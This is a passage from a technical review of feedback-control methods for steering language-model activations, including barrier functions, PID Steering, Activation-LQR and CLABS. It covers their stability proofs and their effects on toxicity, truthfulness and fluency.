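The controller pushes only the first token, while the classifier scores the last one. The push reaches the last token through attention, so it changes the clearance's acceleration before it changes the clearance itself, much as a car's pedals change its speed before its position. The condition on V therefore takes the form A + G·u ≥ B, where u is the push, G is its effect, A is the sum of the terms that do not depend on the push, and B is the required value.

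At each time step, the algorithm computes A, G and B and checks whether the planned push u₀ is sufficient. If it is not, the algorithm adds the smallest correction:

u = u₀ + max(0, B − A − G·u₀)·G/‖G‖²

The length of this correction is the shortfall divided by the length of G, so a shortfall of 1 requires a correction of length 100 when G has length 0.01. If G is zero, the push has no immediate effect, and the algorithm applies the planned push if A is at least B. Otherwise, it reports that it cannot certify safety.

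The only test used a simulated transformer with one attention head and two tokens, each moving on a circle. Across 150 trials, the median closest approach to the toxicity threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier. The control effort (the root-mean-square size of the push) was 24.2, 56 times the ordinary barrier's 0.43. The closest approach still fell below the 0.1 margin in 1.3 percent of trials. Singh and colleagues suggest that the simulation's separate time steps caused these failures, since the proof assumes continuous control.

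They also added disturbances chosen to do the most harm. At a disturbance size of 0.1, the state crossed the toxicity threshold itself in 18 percent of trials, compared with 55 percent for the ordinary barrier. At 0.2 the figures were 65 and 78 percent, so most of the advantage had disappeared.

### What the guarantees cover

The three proofs differ in what they treat as time and in how much they assume.

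| Method | What the proof covers | Time in the proof | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSeCo | The probe's reading is in the band at every corrected layer | None, since it treats each activation separately | A linear probe, followed at most by a function such as the logistic |
| BarrierSteer | Permitted activations stay permitted, and violations shrink | The step from one token to the next, treated as continuous motion | A smooth learned score, and a local equation that describes the motion well |
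| Barrier Lyapunov method | Clearance never falls below the smaller of its starting value and the target | Depth, treated as continuous | A suitable starting state, a smooth classifier, a region where the push has an effect, and a push of unlimited size |

LiSeCo's guarantee is exact apart from rounding errors, but it covers only what the probe measures. Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer has no worst-case guarantee and that a single correction may leave the activation outside the permitted region.

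We can also infer little about later tokens from BarrierSteer's equation. It sets the model's own motion f to zero, as if the controller alone determined how the activation changes. But the next activation comes from a newly sampled word and can be far from the current one. A proof of stability over a token sequence would need an equation for how the activation changes between tokens.

The barrier Lyapunov proof applies only while the state remains in a region where the classifier responds to the last token and the push on the first token can affect the last. Near the edge of this region, G approaches zero and the required push can grow without bound. If the push is limited, the condition may be impossible to satisfy. The idealized transformer in the proof also has no separate layers, causal masking or random sampling. Its time variable runs along the depth axis in Amo Alonso and Pavone's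 scheme, not the generation axis.

### Permitted activations can still produce bad text

Cheng and Amo Alonso state that controlling the activations would guarantee control of the text if, for every possible activation, the probe's score matched the score the text would get after the remaining layers had run. Real probes fall well short of this. In the middle layers, the toxicity probes were about 90 percent accurate on held-out texts, and the sentiment probes were slightly above 80 percent.

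The Spanish experiments show one way this can fail. Gemma's continuations had an average Spanish probability of 0.91 on ordinary prompts but only 0.29 on computer code, where the model often wrote in French or Portuguese instead. The probe had learned only to tell English from Spanish, so it could apparently classify other Romance languages as Spanish. Llama and Mistral did much better on code, at 0.89 and 0.93.

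Fluency is a separate problem because none of these constraints measures it. If a model gets stuck repeating "The train is late", a toxicity controller may not intervene, because the sentence isn't toxic.

The corrections can also cause damage. Even a short correction can produce a very unusual activation if it moves in a direction where activations vary little, so the shortest correction is not always the least harmful. A badly chosen band can also make the controller overcorrect, as MERA's threshold did in Gemma 2 2B.

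Researchers could add a constraint for fluency by training a barrier on activations from looping and normal text. BarrierSteer can already combine several barriers. An activation carries information about earlier tokens, so it might reveal a loop in its first few repetitions. It is still unknown whether a correction at that point would end the loop or produce a different kind of broken text.

The record of corrections could also help test for compounding. At the lowest layer that LiSeCo corrects, the reading before each correction depends only on the text so far. If the corrections there grow as the text gets longer, the steered text is drifting further from the permitted band, and if they shrink, it has taken on the target behavior and needs less steering.

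## Feedback from layer to layer

LiSeCo corrects each layer separately, even though a push at one layer changes what every later layer receives. PID Steering and Activation-LQR account for this by treating the stack of layers as the system, with the layer number in place of time. They derive their pushes from an equation for how an error passes from one layer to the next.

### Constant steering as a proportional controller

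Nguyen and colleagues released PID Steering in October 2025 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. It starts from two sets of texts, such as harmless ones (the target) and toxic ones (the source). The error r(k) at layer k is the usual difference in means, the average target activation minus the average source activation.

A proportional controller with gain K_p gives the push u(k) = K_p·r(k). Adding that push to every activation is the same as constant steering at strength K_p. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that common steering methods are proportional controllers and share their known weaknesses.

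Most methods measure all the gaps in an unsteered model. An earlier method called Mean-AcT can measure them in sequence, with the pushes at lower layers already applied. Suppose the unsteered gap at layer 2 is 1.2, and the push at layer 1 narrows it to 0.7. The sequential version bases its push at layer 2 on 0.7, while the other methods use 1.2. Only the sequential version uses feedback in the ordinary sense, because its measurements include the effects of earlier pushes.

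Removing a direction fits the scheme less well. Nguyen and colleagues write it as h − u(u·h), where the vector u appears twice, so doubling the gain quadruples the amount subtracted from h.

### How an error passes through the layers

For the average error e(k), Nguyen and colleagues derive this equation:

e(k+1) = A(k)·(e(k) − u(k)) + w(k)

The push subtracts u(k) from the error, and the layer transforms the remaining error. A(k) is the layer's average Jacobian, a matrix in which each entry gives the change in one output number per unit of change in one input number, for small changes.

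The disturbance w(k) arises partly because texts differ. Suppose a layer multiplies an error of 1.5 in one pair of texts by 1.2, and an error of 0.5 in another pair by 0.8. The average error after the layer is (1.8 + 0.4)/2 = 1.1. Multiplying the average error before the layer, which is 1, by the average factor, which is also 1, predicts an error of 1. The disturbance includes this difference of 0.1 and whatever the straight-line approximation of the layer leaves out.

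With a single number in place of each vector and matrix, and a proportional push, the equation becomes:

e(k+1) = a(1 − K)e(k) + w

The table follows an initial error of 1 for a = 1 and w = 0.1.

| Layers passed | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −3.2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 4.9 |
| Eventually | 0.20 | 0.10 | Grows without limit |

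With K = 0.5, the error settles at 0.2, where each layer adds as much error as the push removes. Control engineers call this remaining error the steady-state error. With K = 2.5, each push overcorrects, so the error changes sign at every layer and grows. In general, the error settles at w/(1 − a(1 − K)) if a(1 − K) lies between −1 and 1. A higher gain reduces the steady-state error but brings the loop closer to oscillation. At K = 1.9, the steady-state error is only 0.05, but after 32 layers the error still swings around that value by 0.03.

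In a real model, the Jacobian and the disturbance change from layer to layer, so the error may not converge to a fixed value. Nguyen and colleagues therefore prove a weaker property, input-to-state stability. Let M be the largest factor by which any layer's average Jacobian can stretch a vector. If K_p lies between 1 − 1/M and 1 + 1/M, the effect of the initial error fades, and the remaining error is at most a constant multiple of the largest disturbance.

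### The integral and derivative terms

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. PID Steering adds the last two terms to the proportional push:

u(k) = K_p·r(k) + K_i·(r(0) + r(1) + … + r(k−1)) + K_d·(r(k) − r(k−1))

The integral term adds up the errors of all earlier layers. It keeps growing while the error is positive, so a small persistent error eventually produces a push large enough to remove it. The derivative term responds to the change in the error since the previous layer. If the error is falling quickly, this term reduces the push, which is meant to stop the controller from overshooting its target.

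The next table continues the scalar example with K_p = 0.5 and the same disturbance of 0.1.

| Layers passed | Proportional only | With K_i = 0.1 | With K_i = 0.1 and K_d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.21 | −0.16 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The integral term removes the steady-state error. Once the sum of past errors has settled at 1, the term contributes 0.1 at every layer, which cancels the disturbance. But the sum first rises to almost 2, and it can shrink only while the error is negative, so the error overshoots to −0.16.

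Nguyen and colleagues attach several conditions to the result. The loop with an integral term is stable if q + M·K_i < 1, where q is the largest factor by which A(k)(1 − K_p) can stretch a vector. In the example, the left side is 0.6. The integral term can cancel only the part of the disturbance that a push can reach through the layer, and it does so exactly only if the Jacobian and the disturbance settle to constant values.

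The published proof of this result contains an algebra error. The proof bounds the loop by a simpler system whose growth factors are the roots of a polynomial, and the constant term of that polynomial should be q − M·K_i, not q + M·K_i. With the correct sign, the simpler system grows for any positive integral gain, so the bound does not show that the real loop is stable. The stated condition is sufficient in the scalar case with a positive, constant slope a, but the proof does not extend it to real layers with changing matrices.

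Nguyen and colleagues prove that a small enough derivative gain K_d preserves stability. They also state that the derivative term never increases the first overshoot if the error falls steadily until then. Their argument compares the controllers with and without the term over one step from the same starting point, but by that step the term has already changed the earlier errors. Its effect on the overshoot depends on the other gains. In the scalar example, it increases the overshoot slightly, from 0.160 to 0.165. With K_p = 1 and K_i = 0.25, the same derivative gain reduces the overshoot from 0.175 to 0.159.

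The measured errors largely match the theory's predictions. Nguyen and colleagues applied the three controllers to an untrained 150-layer Llama-type network and a trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and tracked how much of the initial average error remained. With the proportional controller, the error levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term brought the error close to zero after a large overshoot, and then adding the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

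A controller in a trained model has far fewer than 150 layers in which to settle. In *Closing the Loop*, Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to a music-writing transformer with 12 sublayers. The integral term had fewer steps to build up and needed a higher gain, but it still removed the error that proportional control left. The best integral gain was eight times as high for pitch as for note duration, so a gain tuned for one attribute may not suit another.

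### Toxicity results

Nguyen and colleagues tested PID Steering on 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text and averaged the results over ten runs. They measured toxicity with a classifier and a language model judge. They added the integral and derivative terms to the sequential version of Mean-AcT, the best earlier sequential method on both models. The table also includes CAA for comparison.

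| | Toxic, classifier | Toxic, judge | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity of output | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, no steering | 4.17% | 13.4% | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1% |
| CAA | 1.20% | 5.4% | 14.60 | 6.85 | 51.7% |
| Sequential Mean-AcT | 0.68% | 3.2% | 14.92 | 6.97 | 51.8% |
| PID Steering | 0.51% | 2.9% | 15.22 | 7.02 | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, no steering | 5.80% | 15.0% | 9.06 | 5.68 | 65.3% |
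| CAA | 1.82% | 6.7% | 9.40 | 5.50 | 64.3% |
| Sequential Mean-AcT | 1.21% | 5.1% | 9.83 | 5.71 | 64.2% |
| PID Steering | 0.72% | 4.4% | 9.56 | 6.08 | 64.5% |

PID Steering reduced toxicity about eightfold in both models. Most of that reduction came from applying any steering, and some of the rest came from measuring the gaps in sequence. The two new terms then lowered the number of toxic continuations per 1,000 prompts from about 7 to 5 in Gemma and from 12 to 7 in Llama. In Gemma, this difference is smaller than the reported spread between runs.

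The integral term also makes the total push larger, so some of the improvement may come from stronger steering rather than better error correction. Gemma's higher perplexity on Wikipedia fits this explanation. For Llama, perplexity on Wikipedia was lower than with Mean-AcT, but the perplexity of the generated text was higher. None of these measures would reliably detect a repetitive loop.

In a sweep of the three gains on Gemma 2 2B, toxicity fell sharply as K_i rose from 0 to 0.05, then levelled off. High integral gains sometimes made the results worse, especially with K_p = 0, but a derivative term prevented much of this. Steering worked at gains well outside the range the theory covers. With K_p = 1, Nguyen and colleagues give 0.1355 as the upper limit for K_i, which implies that M is about 7.4. For that M, proportional control alone is provably stable only for K_p between 0.86 and 1.14.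 The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so steering can still work at K_p = 0, although the proof does not cover that case.

### Pushes computed in advance

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, April 2026) objects that PID Steering is effectively an open-loop method because it computes its control signals offline, before the model is in use.

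The objection is correct for the additive version that Nguyen and colleagues used against toxicity. The method computes its vectors from the errors r(k), which are averages over two datasets, and then adds the same vectors at every token of every new text. This makes it a form of constant steering with a different vector at each layer. It is like recording a thermostat's output in a test house and replaying it in other houses, where the heating would not respond to the temperature.

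PID Steering does use feedback while constructing its vectors, at least in the sequential version. The feedback corrects for how average activations respond to steering at earlier layers. This can produce better vectors than measuring each layer in an unsteered model, but it controls only the average. Two texts with errors of 1 and −1 have an average error of zero, even though both are off target.

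### Activation-LQR

Skifstad and colleagues propose a method that measures the error while the model is running. At each layer k, it compares the newest token's alignment reading, v(k)·h(k), with a setpoint c(k) = λμ(k), where μ(k) is the length of the mean-difference vector at that layer and λ is chosen by the user. Scaling by μ(k) matters because activations and the gaps between the two kinds of text differ greatly in size between layers.

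The same λ can still mean different things for different behaviors. If readings average 12 for target texts and 8 for source texts, then μ is 4 and the setpoint for λ = 1 is also 4, which is below both averages. Skifstad and colleagues found that the effect of a given λ varied between concepts.

To decide how to push, the method uses the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard tool of control engineering since 1960. The regulator needs a linear equation for the system. For a small deviation d(k) from a planned path through the layers, this is:

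d(k+1) ≈ A(k)·d(k) + u(k)

Skifstad and colleagues take the average activations of the target texts as the planned path and compute each layer's Jacobian A(k) there. The regulator then chooses the pushes that minimize a total cost, with T for the last layer:

J = d(T)ᵀQ_T d(T) + Σ [d(k)ᵀQ d(k) + u(k)ᵀR u(k)]

The matrices Q and Q_T set the penalty for missing the target, and R sets the penalty for pushing. Both penalties are quadratic, so one large push incurs a larger penalty than several small ones with the same total. Suppose a single push u must correct a deviation of 1. If squared error and squared push have equal weight, the total penalty is (1 − u)² + u², and the best push is 0.5. If squared push has four times the weight of squared error, the best push is 0.2.

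The regulator also anticipates later layers. Suppose the next layer will triple whatever deviation remains, only the final deviation counts, and no other push is available. The cost is then 9(1 − u)² + u², and the best push is 0.9. If the next layer will instead halve the deviation, the best push is only 0.2, because the layer does some of the work. To account for such effects across the whole stack, the calculation starts at the last layer and works backward. The result is one gain matrix K(k) per layer, and the feedback law is:

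u(k) = (c(k) − v(k)·h(k)) · K(k)v(k)

The first factor is the error, a single number that the method measures at every layer and token. The second is a vector fixed in advance. So Activation-LQR is a proportional controller with preset gains and directions. If K(k) left v(k) unchanged, the rule would amount to clamping with a delay of one layer.

### Are the layers linear enough?

The Jacobians are slow to compute, so recomputing them for every token would be impractical. Skifstad and colleagues compute them once, which is reasonable only if a layer has similar slopes for different texts, a property they call local linearity.

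In one test, researchers sampled 50 Jacobians per layer of Gemma 2 2B and scored the similarity of the directions that each one amplifies most, on a scale from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the score was about 0.8 in early and late layers but lower in the middle layers. For prompts about a single concept, clouds, the middle layers scored around 0.5. Llama and Qwen models showed the same pattern.

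This supports reusing the Jacobians, but the approximation is weakest in the middle layers, where steering often has its largest effect. The score also covers only the most amplified directions, and a steering vector may lie outside them. Still, an outdated Jacobian does less harm in a feedback loop than in a fixed plan, because the controller measures the error again at each layer.

Skifstad and colleagues also prove a bound on the deviation at layer k:

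‖d(k)‖ ≤ ‖Φ(k,1)‖·‖d(1)‖ + Σ ‖Φ(k,i+1)‖·(‖ε(i)‖ + ½L(i)‖d(i)‖²), summed over layers i < k

The matrix Φ(k,i) describes how a deviation at layer i changes by layer k with the controller on. The term ε(i) is the mismatch between the planned path and what the layer would produce starting from that path, and L(i) measures the curvature of the layer's response. If the controlled layers halve every deviation and each layer adds at most 0.1 of new error, the bound approaches 0.2, the same value at which the proportional controller settled. The curvature term grows with the square of the deviation, so the bound weakens quickly far from the planned path.

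In ten test runs on Gemma 2 2B, the deviation stayed below the bound at every layer. On unusual prompts, such as Japanese text steered toward a path for computer code, the bound became looser but tracking remained stable. Skifstad and colleagues estimated the curvature L(i) from sampled runs, so the tests support the bound but do not guarantee it for new texts.

The theorem covers a controller that responds to the entire deviation d(k). The method in use responds only to the part along v(k), and the rest may include most of what makes an activation unusual. Another result bounds the error in the alignment reading, but it assumes that the planned path meets the setpoint at every layer. The average activations of target texts generally don't meet it, since c(k) depends on the λ the user chooses.

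### Offline and online feedback compared

Skifstad and colleagues built Setpoint-PID to separate the benefit of online measurement from that of optimal planning. It uses a PID controller but measures the same error as Activation-LQR while the model runs. They compared it with PID Steering on toxic prompts, with continuations of up to 100 tokens. Each entry gives the share of toxic continuations and the perplexity of the output.

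| | No steering | PID Steering | Setpoint-PID | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.40%, 8.9 | 1.50%, 12.7 | 0.04%, 192 | 0.04%, 11.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16%, 9.0 | 0.86%, 8.2 | 0.80%, 11.7 | 0.18%, 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.40%, 9.0 | 0.34%, 12.7 | 0.66%, 376 | 0.12%, 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14%, 6.7 | 0.70%, 7.6 | 0.66%, 8.1 | 0.12%, 8.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.26%, 8.3 | 0.96%, 7.9 | 0.20%, 8.8 | 0.14%, 9.9 |
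| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.26%, 8.3 | 3.52%, 9.0 | 0.60%, 8.2 | 0.12%, 9.0 |

Online measurement clearly helped in the two largest of these models, made little difference in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and came with a severe loss of fluency in two small models. Feedback at run time therefore does not protect against broken text. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of distinct word pairs rose from 0.67 to 0.84 while perplexity reached 376. The text was varied but incoherent, so a test for repetition would have missed the problem.

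The same experiments cast doubt on the advantage of PID Steering over Mean-AcT. On Gemma 2 2B, Mean-AcT reduced toxicity to 0.50 percent and PID Steering to 0.86 percent, the reverse of the order that Nguyen and colleagues found. On Llama 3 8B the two were nearly equal, at 0.72 and 0.70 percent. The two studies may have used different sampling settings or controller gains, but an improvement that depends on such details only weakly supports the theory behind PID Steering.

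Activation-LQR had the lowest toxicity in most of these comparisons, usually with a moderate rise in perplexity. The largest model tested was Llama 3.1 70B, where toxicity fell from 5.64 to 1.12 percent, a smaller relative reduction than in the other models.

Results on truthfulness favor online measurement more clearly. Skifstad and colleagues multiplied the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA by the share of informative ones:

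| | No steering | PID Steering | Setpoint-PID | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.2 | 48.2 | 58.1 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.6 | 48.5 | 52.1 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.5 | 44.7 | 60.2 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 53.2 | 53.3 | 61.5 | 76.3 |

The published PID Steering scores for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B are identical to the last digit, so at least one set is probably a copying error. Activation-LQR raised the TruthfulQA score of a larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 55.3 to 84.7, but the model's MMLU accuracy fell from 82.8 to 75.4 percent. The steering vectors came from true and false answers in TruthfulQA, so part of the gain may be specific to that test.

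In their concept experiments, Skifstad and colleagues had models continue "Once upon a time" 500 times at each λ setting and counted how often the concept appeared. When they steered toward football and church together, raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 increased the share of football stories from 14 to 81 percent. Raising it further to 2.5 added only 9 percentage points for football but increased the share of church stories from 27 to 62 percent. With a single λ, one behavior can be saturated while another still responds.

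### High setpoints and broken text

A separate test used only highly toxic prompts and varied λ. Without steering, Llama 3 8B wrote toxic text in 39.7 percent of cases, and its distinct-2 score was 0.69.

| λ | Setpoint-PID: toxic | Setpoint-PID: distinct-2 | Activation-LQR: toxic | Activation-LQR: distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 0.72 | 19.2% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.54 | 13.2% | 0.61 |
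| 1.5 | 0.7% | 0.27 | 7.6% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.19 | 3.7% | 0.58 |
| 2.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 1.3% | 0.55 |

Setpoint-PID's text became highly repetitive at λ = 1.5, as text does when a constant steering strength is too high. Skifstad and colleagues suggest that Activation-LQR can reach extreme targets without degrading the text because it accounts for the layers' responses in advance. But at the same λ it also steers less, leaving the text more toxic.

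It is fairer to compare the methods at settings with similar toxicity. Activation-LQR then produced more varied text in the two Qwen models, and Setpoint-PID did in the two Gemma models. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, Setpoint-PID reached 0.4 percent toxicity with a distinct-2 score of 0.58, and Activation-LQR reached 1.0 percent with 0.56. In the two Llama models, Setpoint-PID produced more varied text at moderate levels of toxicity, and Activation-LQR did at the lowest levels. Planning across layers appears to help in some models, but much of its apparent advantage at high λ comes from gentler steering.

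### From one forward pass to hundreds of tokens

A controller that is stable across the layers of one forward pass may not be stable over a whole text. For simplicity, Skifstad and colleagues do not account for token-by-token generation when they design their controller, and they apply it again in each pass. They suggest that a later version could treat random sampling as a disturbance. That would require a limit on the size of the disturbance, but one different word can greatly change the rest of the text.

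Their bound also depends on d(1), the deviation at the first layer, which depends on the text so far. A theorem about tokens would have to show that this starting deviation stays small from one pass to the next. Suppose the controller reduces each starting deviation to a tenth of its size by the last layer, which is all that the layer proofs cover. If the token the model then writes makes the next pass start with 5 times the remaining deviation, the starting deviation halves with each token. If the next pass starts with 12 times the remaining deviation, the starting deviation grows by 20 percent per token, even though the controller works equally well within each pass.

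The number of steps matters too. An error that grows by 5 percent per step is about 5 times as large after 32 layers, which a model might tolerate, but it would be about 40 billion times as large after 500 tokens if nothing limited it. An instability that would be obvious in a long text can therefore go unnoticed across a stack of layers.

Prokopiou and colleagues treated control across layers and control along the generated sequence as separate problems. For the sequence, they built a second controller with its own error signal and gains. Even the ratio of the integral gain for pitch to that for duration differed, at two in this controller and eight in the one across layers.

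The language experiments can't settle the question because they used short texts. Activation-LQR's main toxicity tests stopped at 100 new tokens and its truthfulness tests at 50, and a repetition penalty of 1.2 discouraged loops. To test for a link between the two axes, researchers could turn off the penalty, generate much longer steered texts and record the readings at every layer for every token. Layer instability could not be the cause of looping if the text started to loop while the readings still converged on their setpoints in each pass, but it might be if the readings began to oscillate from layer to layer before the first repetition.

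## Feedback from token to token

A controller that works only across layers starts over with every forward pass, so it has no record of whether the last fifty tokens moved the text toward the target. Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), which Eshraghi and colleagues released in November 2026, keeps this record. It holds the steering vector and its strength fixed and only turns steering on or off at each token.

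### How CLABS decides

At each token, the controller takes these steps:

1. It takes an alignment reading at one middle layer, before any push at this token. It expresses the reading ŝ in standard deviations above or below the average on a set of calibration texts.
2. It computes the error e = s* − ŝ, where s* is the setpoint.
3. It updates a running average of the errors, called a leaky integral: ē ← (1 − β)ē + βe.
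4. It computes a steering probability p = p₀ + κ_p·e + κ_i·ē, and replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1.
5. It draws a random number and applies the push with probability p.
6. If it pushes, it adds αv to the activation, rescales the result to the activation's original length (norm preservation) and limits the projection on v to between 0 and 40.

The constants κ_p and κ_i are the proportional and integral gains. The default settings are s* = 0.75, κ_p = 1.0, κ_i = 0.2 and β = 0.2. This value of β makes the leaky integral cover roughly the last five tokens. Suppose the reading is 0.35, the leaky integral was previously 0.5 and the base probability p₀ is 0.1. The error is 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.4, the leaky integral becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48, and the steering probability is 0.1 + 1.0 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.48, or about 0.6.

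The user sets a budget for the share of tokens to steer, such as half, and the software adjusts the base probability p₀ on separate texts until the controller steers that share. Steering has to be on during this calibration because it changes the later readings that the controller responds to. On new prompts, the actual shares stayed within 4 percentage points of the budget.

Eshraghi and colleagues compare CLABS with their memoryless gate, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), which steers only the tokens with the lowest readings. They calibrate its threshold to the same budget. Unlike CFP, CLABS distinguishes a brief dip from a long decline. With κ_p = 0.2 and κ_i = 0.8, an error that stays at 0.5 eventually raises the steering probability by 0.5, whereas an error that alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 never raises it by more than about 0.14.

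The memory has much less influence at the default gains. A lasting error of 1 raises the probability by 1.2, and an alternating error of 1 raises it by 1.02, before the limits at 0 and 1 apply.

### A stability theorem for tokens

Feedback could make the reading swing or drift, so Eshraghi and colleagues analyze the controller on the first-order model with persistence φ and push effect g. Substituting the steering probability into that model gives an equation for the error:

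e(t+1) = a·e(t) − gκ_i·ē(t) + N + noise

a = φ − gκ_p

N = (1 − φ)(s* − β₀) − g·p₀

Here β₀ is the unsteered level of the reading, and the noise comes from the text and from the random gate. The theorem requires two conditions:

0 ≤ a < 1 and 0 ≤ gκ_i < (2 − β)(1 + a)/β

The first condition keeps the proportional correction smaller than the part of the reading that carries over, so this correction alone cannot flip the sign of the error. The second limits the integral gain, and the limit is looser when the memory is longer. If both hold, the average error converges to a fixed value and its variance stays bounded.

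At that fixed value, the leaky integral equals the error. Setting e(t+1), e(t) and ē(t) equal and leaving out the noise gives the steady-state error:

e = N/(1 − φ + g(κ_p + κ_i))

This example uses φ = 0.9, g = 0.2, an unsteered level of 0 and a base probability of 0.2. With a setpoint of 1, N is 0.1 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.06. The last column uses a setpoint of 3.

| | No feedback | κ_p = 0.2 | κ_p = 0.2, κ_i = 0.8 | Same gains, setpoint 3 |
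|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering probability | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Reading | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Error | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Adding the integral term cuts the error from 0.43 to 0.20. Unlike the ordinary integral in PID Steering, this one is leaky and cannot remove the error completely. Its accumulated value decays, so the correction lasts only if some error remains.

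These figures are averages. With only proportional control, the random gate alone makes the reading vary around 0.57 with a standard deviation of about 0.18.

The error in this example shrinks only because the controller steers more often. In the linear model, the average reading depends on the share of tokens steered, not on which tokens they are, so a gate that steered a random 40 percent of tokens would also reach 0.80. Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes a fixed p₀, while their experiments recalibrate p₀ for every set of gains. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect CLABS to beat a random gate that steers the same share of tokens. Any advantage must come from something the linear model leaves out, such as pushes that work better at some tokens than at others.

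### Saturation and windup

With a setpoint of 3, the formula would require a steering probability of 1.07. The probability can't exceed 1, so CLABS steers every token, as constant steering does, and the reading levels off at g/(1 − φ) = 2. The error stays at 1, and neither a higher gain nor a longer memory can reduce it.

Saturation of this kind causes integral windup. If a controller with an ordinary integral spent 200 tokens with an error of 1, the sum would reach 200. If the text then changed and the error became −1, the controller would need another 200 tokens to bring the sum back to zero, and it could keep pushing the reading up for most of that time even though the reading was already too high. A leaky integral with β = 0.2 never exceeds the largest recent error. In the same situation, it would start at 1 and turn negative after four tokens.

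CLABS can also only push toward the behavior or do nothing. If the reading overshoots, the controller can only stop steering until the reading falls. That works when φ is below 1. If strongly aligned text sustains itself, with φ at 1.01 for example, the shift keeps growing by 1 percent per token even after the steering probability has dropped to 0. A one-sided controller therefore cannot end a repetition loop, although it can stop adding to it.

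With the default gains, the steering probability is probably saturated at 0 or 1 much of the time. When κ_p = 1.0, a change of one standard deviation in the reading moves the probability from 0 to 1. If the readings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the controller steers half the tokens, the probability is at 0 or 1 for about 62 percent of tokens. At those tokens, CLABS acts as a threshold, much like CFP. The theorem assumes a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so it may not describe most decisions in the experiments.

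The same assumption makes the limit on the integral gain hard to use. In the example with κ_p = 0.2 and β = 0.2, the theorem allows any κ_i below about 84. At that limit, an average error of 0.012 would change the probability by 1.

### Experiments at equal budgets

Eshraghi and colleagues tested the two gates on the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The targets were less toxicity, more fear and more sadness. They built each steering vector from ten sparse-autoencoder features and used separate classifiers to score the text for the target behavior. The other gates steered random tokens, tokens where the model was uncertain of the next word, or tokens that the autoencoder reconstructed well. All gates used the same vector, layer and strength.

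At equal budgets, CFP and CLABS changed the behavior most for both models and all three targets. At the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times that of the random and uncertainty gates, and CLABS did best. The differences between the gates shrank at larger budgets. On fear and sadness, steering about half the tokens with CLABS had 89 to 92 percent of the effect of steering every token.

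To measure side effects, Eshraghi and colleagues had the steered models answer 200 ordinary instructions. The table gives the perplexity of the answers when each gate steered half the tokens.

| | No steering | Every token | Random half | CFP | CLABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, less toxicity | 23.0 | 41.2 | 30.2 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| Gemma, fear | 23.0 | 48.6 | 33.1 | 27.1 | 25.4 |
| Llama, less toxicity | 21.4 | 36.9 | 27.8 | 22.8 | 22.3 |
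| Llama, sadness | 21.4 | 40.3 | 30.2 | 24.6 | 23.6 |

Diversity followed the same order. In the first of these settings, distinct-2 was 0.91 without steering. It fell to 0.68 with constant steering, 0.81 with the random gate, 0.89 with CFP and 0.90 with CLABS. Choosing which tokens to steer by their reading clearly helped. The further gain from memory was small and within the reported spread.

Two language models also judged whether each steered answer was better than the unsteered one. For toxicity reduction, CFP and CLABS were the only gates that won more than half the comparisons at every budget under both judges. Steering for fear or sadness usually made the answers worse with any gate. For fear, at a budget of half the tokens, CLABS won 45 percent of the comparisons under one judge, CFP won 47 percent and the random gate won 41 percent.

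A separate experiment removed parts of the controller. It steered half the tokens in texts of up to 64 tokens to make Gemma less toxic.

| | Reduction in toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 8.4 |
| Constant probability, no feedback | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Leaky integral only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current error only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Feedback doubled the reduction at the same number of steered tokens. Most of the improvement came from responding to the current error. Memory added 0.03, slightly more than the standard deviation between runs. The default gains give memory little weight, so even this improvement is surprising, and the experiment is worth repeating with more runs.

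The same number of pushes can produce different amounts of steering, because the limits on the projection change the size of some pushes. In Llama, the push toward fear has a strength of 3. Ignoring the rescaling, it moves a token's projection from 5 to 8, but it moves a projection of −10 to 0, a change of 10. A gate that selects low readings may therefore steer more in total with the same number of pushes, which could explain part of the larger effect on behavior.

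The fixed strength may also favor some gates. *A Coin Flip Per Token*, which introduced the random gate, found that the best strength consistently rose as the share of steered tokens fell. A random gate that steers few tokens might therefore do better at a higher strength than the one used in the comparison with CLABS.

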